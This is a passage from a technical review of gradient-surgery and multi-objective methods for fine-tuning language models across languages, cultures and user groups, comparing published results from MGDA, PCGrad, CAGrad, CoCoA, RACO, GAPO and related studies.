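This saves memory because the temporary copies are only as large as a bucket. In an 8-billion-parameter model, one language's full gradient takes 16 GB, but its share of a bucket takes 1 GB. On Qwen3-8B, peak memory was 85.9 GB per processor when Hoang and colleagues treated the whole model as one bucket, and less than 62 GB with smaller buckets. Training Llama-3-8B took 0.7 to 0.8 hours, compared with 0.6 for ordinary fine-tuning.

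MGDA keeps its first-order guarantee in this form. The inner product for the whole model is the sum of those for the buckets, so an update that harms no language in any bucket harms none overall. (As with the other methods, the guarantee does not cover AdamW, which Hoang and colleagues used for training.)

But the bucket version can also stop too early. MGDA normally stops at a Pareto stationary point, where one set of weights makes the average of the groups' gradients zero across the whole model. With buckets, it stops when each bucket has some set of weights that does this, and the weights can differ between buckets. Every Pareto stationary point satisfies this weaker condition, but many other points do too. (The first version of the paper mistakenly called the condition stricter.)

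Suppose a model has two parameters, each in its own bucket, and the gradients are $g_A = (3, -1)$ and $g_B = (-1, 3)$. The groups' gradients have opposite signs in both buckets, so bucket-level MGDA and PCGrad both return zero. An ordinary descent step using the average gradient, $(1, 1)$, would lower both groups' losses by $2\eta$, because group A would gain more from the first bucket than it lost from the second, and group B would gain more from the second than it lost from the first. Resolving conflicts separately in each bucket prevents these trade-offs between buckets. With real buckets of 500 million parameters, such complete opposition is much less likely.

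### Results on four models

Hoang and colleagues trained on 1,000 conversations and 630 worked reasoning problems in English, and on Gemini 2.0 Flash translations of all 1,630 into each of the other seven languages. They tested the models on reading comprehension, science questions, mathematics and general knowledge in these eight languages and in five that were not in the fine-tuning data (German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese).

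The most informative comparison is with balanced training, which uses equal amounts of every language in each step and averages their gradients. Ordinary fine-tuning mixes the languages at random, so their shares vary from step to step. The table shows average scores in per cent.

| Model and test languages | Before | Ordinary | Balanced | MGDA | CAGrad | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 38.8 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 46.9 |
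| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 43.5 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 47.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 63.4 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68.4 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 44.3 | 50.7 | 51.3 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 50.1 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 71.2 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.7 | 70.0 |
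| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.3 |

On the eight training languages, the three methods beat balanced training by 0.8 to 1.8 points and ordinary fine-tuning by 1.6 to 2.9 points. On the two Llama models, balancing the batches alone accounted for about half of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

The improvement was uneven across languages. Of the 96 comparisons with balanced training (eight languages, four models and three methods), 79 showed a gain, 16 a loss and one no change. Indonesian gained in all twelve of its comparisons, by 2.0 to 5.8 points, and accounted for 40 per cent of the total improvement. Without it, the average gains would range from 0.2 to 1.6 points.

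Swahili had the lowest score on every model and accounts for seven of the 16 losses. MGDA left it 0.5 to 2.8 points below balanced training on all four models, CAGrad lowered it on both Llama models, and PCGrad lowered it on one. MGDA is designed to improve every group at each step, but relative to the model one step earlier rather than to balanced training, and Swahili did end up 1.6 to 4.9 points above the original models. MGDA aims for the same first-order improvement in every group with a positive weight, so it gives less weight to groups with large gradients. If Swahili had the largest gradients because the models had the most to learn in it, MGDA would have slowed its progress.

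Some languages scored lower after fine-tuning than before it. All three conflict-handling methods (MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad) left Chinese, Arabic and Indonesian below their original scores on Qwen3-4B, and Indonesian and Bengali below theirs on Qwen3-8B. Across both Qwen models and all 13 test languages, ordinary fine-tuning lowered 22 of 26 scores, balanced training lowered 19, MGDA and PCGrad each lowered 14, and CAGrad lowered 10. The three methods reduced the harm considerably, but none kept every language at or above its original score on either model.

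### Where the gain might come from

Every method trained on the same examples, so data selection cannot explain these results, but better language weights might explain some of them. Hoang and colleagues weighted the languages equally in the balanced baseline and did not tune the weights. Equal weighting seems to have suited Indonesian badly, since balanced training lowered its score by 1.4 to 2.3 points relative to ordinary fine-tuning on every model. Simply giving Indonesian more weight might recover part of the gain. ConGrad also lacked a baseline with tuned fixed weights, though it did include one with adaptive sampling.

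The methods may also have helped by regularising training. Their average gain over balanced training was similar on Llama-3-8B (1.3 points), where cosines were often negative, and Qwen3-8B (1.2 points), where they were mostly positive. If the methods helped mainly by resolving conflict, that difference should have been larger. The five untrained languages gained slightly more than the eight trained ones, an average of 1.6 points compared with 1.4. The largest gains in untrained languages came on Qwen3-4B, where balanced fine-tuning had lowered scores in those languages the most.

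This pattern suggests that the methods work partly by preserving the original model's abilities. A lower learning rate or fewer passes through the data might have a similar effect without computing separate gradients for each language. Testing these alternatives over several training runs would also show whether differences of about a point are reliable, since the scores include no measure of variation between runs.

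In the first version of their paper, Hoang and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B to compare buckets with conflict handling over the whole model. Buckets raised the average in the trained languages by 0.2 to 0.9 points, but in the untrained languages they lowered PCGrad's result by 0.8 points. Buckets also save memory, which is a better reason to use them than these small differences in accuracy.

### Why languages are an easier case

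Speakers of different languages mostly want compatible things from a model. In the study by Hoang and colleagues, the right answer to a mathematics problem is the same in Korean and Bengali, and the training examples were translations of one another. ConGrad's prompts differed between languages, but one model judged all the responses using the same instructions, so the preference data reflected that model's preferences rather than those of Korean or Arabic speakers. Li and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier version that the method still needs testing with human annotations.

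The language of a prompt also works as a group label. When gradients conflict, the model can learn to process Arabic and Italian differently without making results worse for either group. Hoang and colleagues found signs of this. Their methods made the languages easier to tell apart in the model's early and late layers than ordinary fine-tuning did, while the middle layers remained mixed. They treat this as an association, not proof of what caused the better scores. The pattern fits the earlier calculation in which projection trained the model to use a group label.

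When two groups write in the same language, a model can't use language to tell which group a user belongs to, so good results across languages are weak evidence of how these methods would handle a disagreement between people who ask the same question in the same words.

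## Does it help when the groups differ in culture or values?

Researchers have found that real groups of people who write in the same language can judge the same answer differently, and that models trained on their judgements then behave differently. But the main test of gradient surgery on cultural preferences used projection to resolve conflict between two kinds of prompt, not two groups of people, and the projection made no difference to the results.

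### Whose ratings train the model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate an uncensored 7-billion-parameter model's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The answers each person rated were drawn at random from the same pool of about 1,760, so differences in topic are unlikely to explain differences between the groups' ratings.

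Men had 18 per cent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27 per cent higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44 per cent higher for Black than for White participants. Country made no significant difference on any of the five qualities. (The paper presents these figures as differences in the ratings themselves, which makes them sound larger than they are. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, 18 per cent lower odds would mean that about 45 per cent of men did.)

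Differences like these don't necessarily make two groups' gradients conflict. If men find every answer slightly less toxic than women do, both groups can still rank the answers in the same order, and a preference pair records only the order. People within each of the six groups that Ali and colleagues compared also disagreed a lot about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity ratings within these groups.

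Ali and colleagues found that different groups' ratings produced different models. They used DPO to fine-tune a separate copy of each of seven models on each group's ratings, then scored the results with GPT-4o-mini. Both groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 4.9 points higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 4.6 points higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. These effects are modest. Fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings.

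Discarding disagreement had a larger effect. Toxicity fell by 24 points when Ali and colleagues kept every rating, 23 when they averaged the ratings of each answer, 16 when they took a majority vote, and 4 when they kept only answers on which all raters agreed. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of answers, so the last method left very little data, which probably explains much of its poor result. But averaging and majority voting both leave about one rating per answer, so the amount of data is less likely to explain the difference between them. This is a reason for caution about filters like ConGrad's, which remove the examples that fit the consensus least.

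Each group had its own model, so the study cannot show whether training a shared model on one group's ratings makes it worse for another. Also, no members of any group judged the fine-tuned models.

### Equal training, unequal gains

A group can benefit less than others even when it has its own model. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, compared 13 groups of Americans, divided by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They used a language model to turn survey questions collected by the Pew Research Center into chat messages and to write replies arguing for each possible answer. In every preference pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer in the survey.

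Zhao and colleagues then trained one adapter per group on each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Groups they compared, such as men and women, had the same questions and the same number of pairs. The table shows the percentage of about 265 new questions on which the model favoured the group's most common answer, averaged over the four models.

| Group | Before | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
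| Democrats | 40.5 | 53.4 | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9 | 41.7 | 6.8 |
| Women | 39.0 | 48.2 | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8 | 43.6 | 2.8 |
| Never married | 40.3 | 49.1 | 8.8 |
| Married or partnered | 40.0 | 44.9 | 4.9 |

Women gained about three times as much as men and overtook them. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in gain excluded zero for all three pairs in the table, but not for any comparison by education or income. These intervals account for the choice of test questions but not the randomness of training, because Zhao and colleagues trained each adapter only once. The researchers suggest that Republicans may have gained less because the original models already leaned towards Democratic opinions, but they did not test this.

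These results show that unequal gains from joint training are not evidence of negative interference. If men gained less than women from a shared model, they might also have gained less from separate models.

Zhao and colleagues also came closer to measuring harm between groups, using questions where two groups' most common answers differed. The original models chose each group's answer 29.1 per cent of the time. After DPO for one group, the models chose that group's answer 40.6 per cent of the time and the other group's 28.0 per cent, a gain of 11.5 points and a loss of 1.1. Most of the gain came from answers that matched neither group, whose share fell from 41.8 to 31.4 per cent. On questions with only two answers, any gain for one group would have to come from the other.

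The 1.1-point loss is an average over five kinds of group and four models. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two rates after training differed from each other, but not whether the drop from 29.1 to 28.0 could be due to chance.

Training also changed behaviour unrelated to the survey questions. Zhao and colleagues tested for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or honest judgement. In one test, the models responded to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and been judged by other readers to be in the wrong. Training on Republicans' answers made all four models less affirming towards these users, while training on Democrats' answers made three of the four more affirming. In another test, the user questioned the model's first answer to a factual question. The Llama model changed a right answer to a wrong one on 18.5 per cent of questions after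 training on Democrats' answers, and on 25.3 per cent after training on Republicans' answers.

The factual questions contained no information about the user, so these changes would affect all users. GEM would not detect them if its memory held only preference pairs about political and social opinions.

### CoCoA's version of gradient surgery

*CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient surgery to a cultural bias in language models, which often favour Western names, foods and drinks even when a prompt refers to another culture. For example, a model completing a sentence about a typical Korean dessert drink may score espresso higher than sikhye, a sweet rice drink. CoCoA trains the model to prefer the local item when the prompt contains a cultural cue. When there is no cue, as in a sentence about drinking something alone at home, the model should favour neither.

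The bias score is the percentage of comparisons in which the Western item scores higher than the local one. An item's score is its log-probability in the sentence, adjusted for how common the item is in general. The target bias score is 0 with a cue and 50 without one.

Training uses the same two items in both kinds of prompt, with three losses.

- The loss for prompts with a cue has the same form as DPO's. It falls as the local item's score rises relative to the Western item's.
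- The loss for prompts without a cue is the squared difference between the two scores, so it is lowest when they are equal.
- A drift penalty, also for prompts without a cue, keeps that difference near its value in the original model.

The first loss gives one gradient and the other two together give a second. When the two gradients conflict, CoCoA removes only part of the conflicting component:

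$$g_i' = g_i - \frac{d_j}{d_i + d_j}\,\frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\, g_j .$$

Here $d_i$ is the recent distance between objective $i$'s bias score and its target. PCGrad uses 1 instead of the fraction $d_j/(d_i+d_j)$. The objective further from its target keeps more of its gradient, so the rule resembles how FedFV favors the clients with the highest losses.

Removing only part of the component voids PCGrad's guarantee for two groups. In the running example, with $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (-3, 1)$, suppose both objectives are equally far from their targets. The projected gradients are $(0.55, 0.15)$ and $(-1.5, 1)$, and their average is $(-0.475, 0.575)$. A step along this average raises A's loss by about $0.48\eta$ and lowers B's by $2\eta$. Ordinary averaging would raise A's loss by $\eta$, while PCGrad would lower it slightly. If A is much further from its target than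 B, the rule becomes one-sided projection in A's favour.

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B had average bias scores of 36.4 with a cue and 43.4 without, which were 36.4 and 6.6 away from their targets. If the training batches were similar, CoCoA at first removed about 85 per cent of the conflicting component from the gradient for prompts without a cue, but only about 15 per cent from the gradient for prompts with one.

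Lee and colleagues tested four models in ten language settings: Arabic, Chinese, Gujarati, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Malayalam, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese. They trained a separate adapter for each. On average, the bias score with a cue fell from 43 to 24, and the score without a cue ended at 50.2. An older method, BiasEdit, is designed to produce neutrality in every context and did not distinguish between the two kinds of prompt. On Llama in Korean, it lowered the score with a cue from 47.0 to 20.8 but also lowered the score without a cue from 49.4 to 21.8.

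### The same result without projection

Lee and colleagues then retrained Llama with a plain weighted sum of the two gradients and changed nothing else. The table shows this comparison and several other variants, averaged over the ten language settings.

| Training | Bias score with a cue (target 0) | Bias score without a cue (target 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| CoCoA with projection | 15.2 | 50.3 |
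| CoCoA with a weighted sum | 15.3 | 49.9 |
| CoCoA, default loss weights | 15.0 | 53.5 |
| No loss for prompts with a cue | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| No equal-score loss for prompts without a cue | 13.4 | 37.0 |
| No drift penalty | 15.2 | 58.8 |

Projection changed the two scores by 0.1 and 0.4 points, well within the standard errors of about 1.3 and 0.9. Lee and colleagues had chosen the loss weights in runs that used projection, so any bias from that choice should have favoured projection. They conclude that the improvement came from training on both kinds of prompt, and they keep projection only as a safeguard that adds little computation.

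Training on one objective alone did harm the other. Without the loss for prompts with a cue, the bias score on those prompts rose from 36.4 to 54.6, so training made the original problem worse. A weighted sum of both losses was enough to prevent this. This may be because the cue works like a group label, or because the gradients seldom conflicted. Counting how often projection changed the update would help to separate these explanations.

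The weights affected the results much more than projection did. Raising the weight of the drift penalty from 0 to 3 lowered the score without a cue by 11.7 points, from 58.8 to 47.1. The default weights worked well for most languages, but Lee and colleagues used validation data to adjust the drift weight for four of the ten Llama settings.

CoCoA's two gradients correspond to two contexts rather than two populations, since the same Korean speaker might write both kinds of prompt. Native speakers marked which prompts called for a local item, and the preferences followed from those labels, so the data contain no disagreement between people about which answer is better. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a weighted sum can match projection when the prompt shows which behaviour to use, but it does not test what happens when two groups want different answers to the same prompt.

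### One adapter for ten language settings

Lee and colleagues came closer to testing shared training when they trained a single adapter on the pooled data from all ten settings. With a cue, the bias score was 17.2, compared with 15.2 for separate adapters, so the shared adapter kept about 91 per cent of the improvement. Without a cue, the score was 56.2 instead of 50.3. The shared model therefore leaned towards Western items about as much as the original model had leaned towards local ones.

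Part of this difference comes from the loss weights. The shared adapter used the default weights, and with those weights even separate adapters scored 53.5. The remaining 2.7 points are consistent with interference between the settings, but Lee and colleagues caution that they did not separate the two effects. With standard errors of 1.4 and 1.7, the remaining difference could also be due to chance. The results are averages over the ten settings, so they do not show whether sharing harmed any one language.

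The cultures in this test may also have been unusually compatible. In prompts with a cue, training separate adapters lowered the Western item's log-probability by 6.87 on average and raised the local item's by only 0.21. The model had mainly learned to reject Western items when the prompt referred to another culture, which is the same behavior in Korean, Arabic and Hindi. A harder test would require one adapter to distinguish Korean items from Japanese ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks always use a Western item for comparison and so cannot show how the method handles several non-Western cultures at once.

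Projection could not have helped with interference between languages here, because CoCoA applies it between the two kinds of prompt, not between the settings.

### Mixed results from pooling cultures

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* that training on several cultures together causes interference. They compared models trained on one culture with models trained on five. The training data came from the World Values Survey, an international poll in which people from different cultures often answer the same question differently. One version of the data used 50 survey questions, and another was an augmented dataset built from them. They used supervised fine-tuning throughout, without gradient surgery.

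Zhang and colleagues tested the models on tasks such as detecting hate speech or spam in five languages, and on questions about the customs of five countries. The table gives F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. Each language score is an average over two tasks.

| Test | Survey data, one culture | Survey data, five cultures | Augmented data, one culture | Augmented data, five cultures |
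|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic text | 43.0 | 37.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |
| Bengali text | 49.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 49.3 |
| Chinese text | 23.0 | 23.6 | 31.8 | 36.4 |
| Spanish text | 49.8 | 45.4 | 53.4 | 50.6 |
| Turkish text | 52.6 | 44.5 | 58.5 | 57.9 |
| Customs in China | 42.5 | 44.0 | 47.6 | 53.3 |
| Customs in Germany | 45.5 | 45.1 | 59.2 | 52.4 |
| Customs in South Korea | 49.2 | 47.1 | 47.7 | 46.8 |
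| Customs in Spain | 48.8 | 64.4 | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| Customs in Turkey | 50.1 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 49.3 |

Pooling lowered the score in 11 of the 20 comparisons and raised it in the other nine. On average, it lowered scores by 0.5 points with the survey data and raised them by 1.6 points with the augmented data. Zhang and colleagues take the lack of consistent improvement as confirmation of interference between cultures, but such mixed results support at most a weak version of that claim. The pooled models also trained on more data, which could have hidden some interference. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points for the pooled model on one of the Arabic tasks.

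Their own system, CultureManager, trains a separate adapter for each culture on examples written to resemble the test tasks. When they replaced these with one shared adapter, scores fell by more than in the comparisons above. They attribute the larger drop to the variety of task formats, so some of the interference may have been between tasks rather than cultures.

### The missing experiment

Literature searches in late 2026 found no experiment that applies PCGrad or GEM to preferences from real groups of people and reports how the results changed for each group. Such work may exist, but the closest studies in those searches change the groups' rewards instead of projecting their gradients.

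*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) deals with unequal influence in GRPO. Suppose each response either passes or fails by a group's standards. With GRPO's usual scaling of rewards, a group whose responses pass half the time contributes a signal about 1.7 times as strong as a group whose responses pass 10 or 90 per cent of the time. The proposed method scales each group's rewards by that group's own past average and spread. (If a group's pass rate stays constant, this gives the same signal strength as before, so the example explains the problem better than the solution.)

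*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares ways of combining scores from different groups, each of which rates the model's responses with its own preference predictor. A server merges these scores into one reward, so it has no separate group gradients to project.

A direct test would need both groups to judge the same answers, as in the study by Ali and colleagues, but with far more data. That study had only 138 Black participants, which gives 690 toxicity ratings, so at least six in ten answers had no rating from a Black participant.

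Researchers could start from one model and train separate versions on each group's preferences and shared versions on both groups' preferences. Some of the shared runs would use PCGrad, and others would use weighted sums with several weights. To test GEM, researchers would train on one group and then the other, with and without the constraint, and compare the results with mixing some of the first group's pairs into the second group's training data. Running every version with and without a label in the prompt identifying the user's group would show how much of any benefit depends on that label.

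The same experiment should include artificial groups made by randomly splitting the participants in half. Zhao and colleagues suggest using such groups to find out which properties of the data cause unequal gains. Here, if projection helped the random groups as much as the real ones, regularisation would explain the benefit better than the removal of conflict between groups.

New members of each group would then compare the trained models' answers with those of the starting model, and PCGrad's answers with those of the best weighted sum. With 1,000 independent votes per group for each comparison, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. Each method would also need several training runs, because the random order of the training data could cause a difference of that size.

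## What do experiments with conflicting objectives add?

Most researchers who have combined gradient methods with preference training used objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of groups of people. Most users want both to some extent, so these experiments cannot show what happens when one group's gain is another's loss. They do show how the methods behave in a language model, and a few test how a method handles conflicts separately from its other parts.

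### RACO: CAGrad on preference losses

Chen and colleagues apply CAGrad to DPO in a method they call RACO (reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives). Each objective has its own preferred response in a pair, which gives one DPO loss per objective. The developer sets a weight $w_i$ for each objective, and the weights sum to 1. Each training step works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each objective's loss and the weighted sum $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$.
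2. Find CAGrad's correction mix, the non-negative shares $p_i$ that add up to 1 and minimise $\langle G_p, g_0\rangle + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\lVert G_p\rVert$, where $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$.
3. Clip each share to the developer's weight, $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$, and form $\tilde G = \sum_i \tilde p_i g_i$.
4. Step against

$$d = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{\tilde G}{\lVert \tilde G\rVert}.$$

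The third step is new. Chen and colleagues found that without it, CAGrad could become unstable in language models. They attribute this to noise in the gradients, which makes the correction partly random, and to unequal weights. The low-weight objective is left worst off in $g_0$, so CAGrad corrects strongly towards it. In a run with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, CAGrad gave a large share of the correction to the objective with weight 0.2.

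Suppose CAGrad assigns shares of 0.3 and 0.7 in that run. Clipping turns them into 0.3 and 0.2, so the low-weight objective supplies 40 per cent of the mix instead of 70. The fourth step always scales the correction to the same length, so clipping changes only the correction's direction.

Clipping therefore has no effect when the correction consists of a single gradient. In the running example, with equal weights and $c = 0.5$, CAGrad's correction consists only of A's gradient. Clipping halves A's share and the rescaling restores it, so the update does not change.

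When clipping does take effect, it reduces the protection of the objective with the low weight. Chen and colleagues illustrate this using a tiny model with two prompts and two completely opposed objectives, weighted 0.05 and 0.95.

| Training | Loss, weight 0.05 | Loss, weight 0.95 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
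| Clipped CAGrad, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The paper presents the faster fall in the weighted loss as the benefit of clipping. But if the first objective were a group making up 5 per cent of users, clipping would have more than doubled the rise in that group's loss, from 0.36 to 0.78. On the first step, plain CAGrad lowered both losses, while the clipped version raised the small group's loss by more than minimising the weighted sum did.

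### What the convergence result promises

Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to a stationary point of the weighted loss $L_w = \sum_i w_i L_i$, which is also Pareto stationary. If the gradients are exact, $c$ is below 1 and the step size $\eta$ is small enough, then after $T$ steps

$$\min_{t<T}\ \lVert \nabla L_w(\theta_t)\rVert^2 \ \le\ \frac{2\,L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T}.$$

The bound is tightest at $c = 0$, which is ordinary training on the weighted sum, and 2.8 times as loose at $c = 0.8$, the largest value in the experiments. A second theorem, for two objectives, shows that clipping gives a larger guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss at each step than unclipped CAGrad, but it does not compare clipping with training on the weighted sum.

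The result therefore guarantees the same kind of endpoint as a weighted sum. In the tiny model, as with the single disputed pair earlier, conflict handling only delays the outcome, and all three methods eventually reach losses of 3.00 and 0.05. A language model has many stationary points, and RACO may reach a better one, but the theorem does not guarantee that. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof does not cover training on random batches, which is how they trained their models.

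### RACO's results on summaries and safety

The first task was summarising Reddit posts, using about 93,000 pairs of summaries. Human annotators chose the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one automatically counted as more concise. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with five weightings. They compared RACO with DPO on the weighted sum of the losses and with AMoPO, a method that adapts the weights during training.

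The comparison with the weighted sum isolates the effect of conflict handling fairly well, because both methods use the same data, losses and weights. RACO had the best trade-offs on both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality on Llama, but only RACO also improved conciseness. RACO did have one advantage, because Chen and colleagues tuned $c$ for each model family and the weighted sum has no equivalent setting.

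The way they measured success shows where the gain came from. For each held-out pair, the score is $\sigma(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x))$, which is between 0 and 1. When quality and conciseness favour different summaries, the two scores for that pair add up to exactly 1, whatever the model does. If 60 per cent of held-out pairs conflict, as in the full dataset, and $a$ is the average score on the rest, then

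$$m_{\text{quality}} + m_{\text{conciseness}} = 0.6 + 0.8\,a .$$

Whenever RACO beat the weighted sum on both objectives, it must have done better on pairs where the objectives agree. For two groups of users, the equivalent gain would come from a model learning their shared preferences better. On pairs where the groups disagree, any gain in this score for one group would still be a loss for the other.

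The second task was safety training on BeaverTails, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives. RACO again had better trade-offs between the two, as measured by the scoring models. GPT-5.1 then compared RACO's answers with those of the two other methods, putting harmlessness first. RACO won 51 to 79 per cent of comparisons on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, but only 46 to 64 per cent on the Gemma one. The percentages imply 83 prompts per comparison, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points. Many of these results are therefore compatible with no difference between the methods.

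### Rescaling, projection or something else?

Other methods change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell whether conflict handling helped.

Under MGDA, nearly optimized objectives limit progress on the others. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAPO, which is meant to prevent this. GAPO divides each gradient by its length, or by its squared length, before applying MGDA, so objectives with longer gradients improve more.

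When there are two objectives and each gradient is divided by its length, GAPO averages the two directions, because the shortest vector on the line between two equally long gradients is their midpoint. In the running example, the update is about $(0.03, 0.16)$, which lowers A's loss by $0.03\eta$ and B's by $0.08\eta$. To save memory, Li and colleagues use only the gradients of the model's last layer to work out the combination, so the first-order guarantee does not extend to the other layers.

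They trained Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows scores from the same reward models that they used in training.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Adaptive reward weights | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 |
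| GAPO, divided by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Training on either objective alone severely damaged the other, while every joint method in the table improved both. MGDA did about as well as a method that adjusts the reward weights without comparing gradients. The difference between the MGDA and GAPO results comes from rescaling, not from conflict handling.

A version of GAPO called P-GAPO lets the developer set a weight for each objective. It beat a weighted sum of rewards at weights of 0.4 and 0.6 but did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. P-GAPO is itself a weighted sum of the rescaled gradients, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of conflict handling either. P-GAPO also gives up GAPO's protection, since at weights of 0.2 and 0.8 a small step harms the low-weight objective whenever the cosine between the two gradients is below −0.25.

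*ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) uses PCGrad to train a reward model. The reward model scores possible next tokens on sensitivity, empathy, non-judgement, truthfulness and helpfulness, and these scores steer a frozen language model as it writes. The user can set the weight of each quality. PCGrad has no first-order guarantee with five objectives, and the projected gradients update only the reward model, not the language model.

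On their own benchmark, with Llama 3 as the language model, the full method scored 0.829 for matching the requested weights. A version that trained the reward model on summed losses scored 0.644, but it also left out the part of the method that subtracts a "harm vector" from the language model's parameters, so no comparison isolates the effect of the projection. With Mistral, a variant that replaced PCGrad with a combination of the gradients' main shared directions beat the full method on three of five test sets. The Llama results need checking, since five of the seven methods have identical scores on two different test sets.

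*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest tests of individual components. When gradients conflict, its method uses PCGrad if the objectives have equal standing and one-sided projection if one has priority. When gradients agree, it shifts a small amount of influence from the longer gradient to the shorter one. For example, if one gradient is four times as long as the other and their cosine is 0.5, the ratio of their contributions falls from 4 to 3.6.

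Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on two tasks. In one, helpfulness and harmlessness were equally important. In the other, the model solved mathematics problems, and correctness had priority over brevity. They repeated each training run three times.

| Update | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Maths accuracy (%) | Maths length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 | 66.66 | 2,554 |
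| Projection only | 5.21 | 6.71 | 66.15 | 2,448 |
| Rebalancing only | 5.56 | 6.86 | 65.46 | 2,457 |
| Plain sum | 5.19 | 6.70 | 66.04 | 2,400 |

Almost all of the gain in helpfulness and harmlessness came from rebalancing gradients that already agreed. The runs with projection only and with a plain sum recorded no conflicts, so both applied the same update and the small difference between their results is noise. Gradients conflicted only in the runs with rebalancing, late in training, and projecting the conflicting gradients added 0.03 to helpfulness and 0.05 to harmlessness.

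In mathematics, giving correctness priority raised accuracy by 1.2 points when the method also rebalanced gradients. Without rebalancing, it raised accuracy by 0.1 points over a plain sum, less than the spread between runs. Answers were also longer with projection, as expected when nothing protects the secondary objective.

### Should training allow temporary losses?

All these methods try to limit losses on individual objectives. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that forbidding temporary losses makes training stop too early, because a model may have to get worse on one objective before it can improve on all of them.

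Their alternative, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), works on advantages, which measure how much better or worse a choice of token scores than expected. When objective $k$ has a negative advantage $A_k$, PLC adds up the other objectives' advantages,

$$S_k = \frac{\sum_{j\neq k} w_j A_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{j\neq k} w_j^2}},$$

and, if $S_k$ is positive, multiplies the loss to objective $k$ by $2\sigma(-S_k/\tau)$. The more the others gain, the less the loss counts. The developer sets $\tau$, which controls how sharply this happens.

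Suppose two objectives have equal weight, and a token is worth +1 to the first and −2 to the second. A weighted sum gives −0.5, so training makes the token less likely. With $\tau = 0.5$, PLC counts only 24 per cent of the −2, which gives +0.26, so training makes the token more likely.

This rule does not require the loss to be temporary. Tan and colleagues treat a stationary point as a trap if some direction would still benefit the other objectives at the expense of one. But with two opposed objectives, such a direction exists at every compromise where their gradients are not zero, including the best possible one, so the definition cannot distinguish a trap from a trade-off. Their proof that PLC escapes to a better point assumes that the weighted total curves upwards in the direction that benefits the other objectives, which is close to assuming that a better point exists there.

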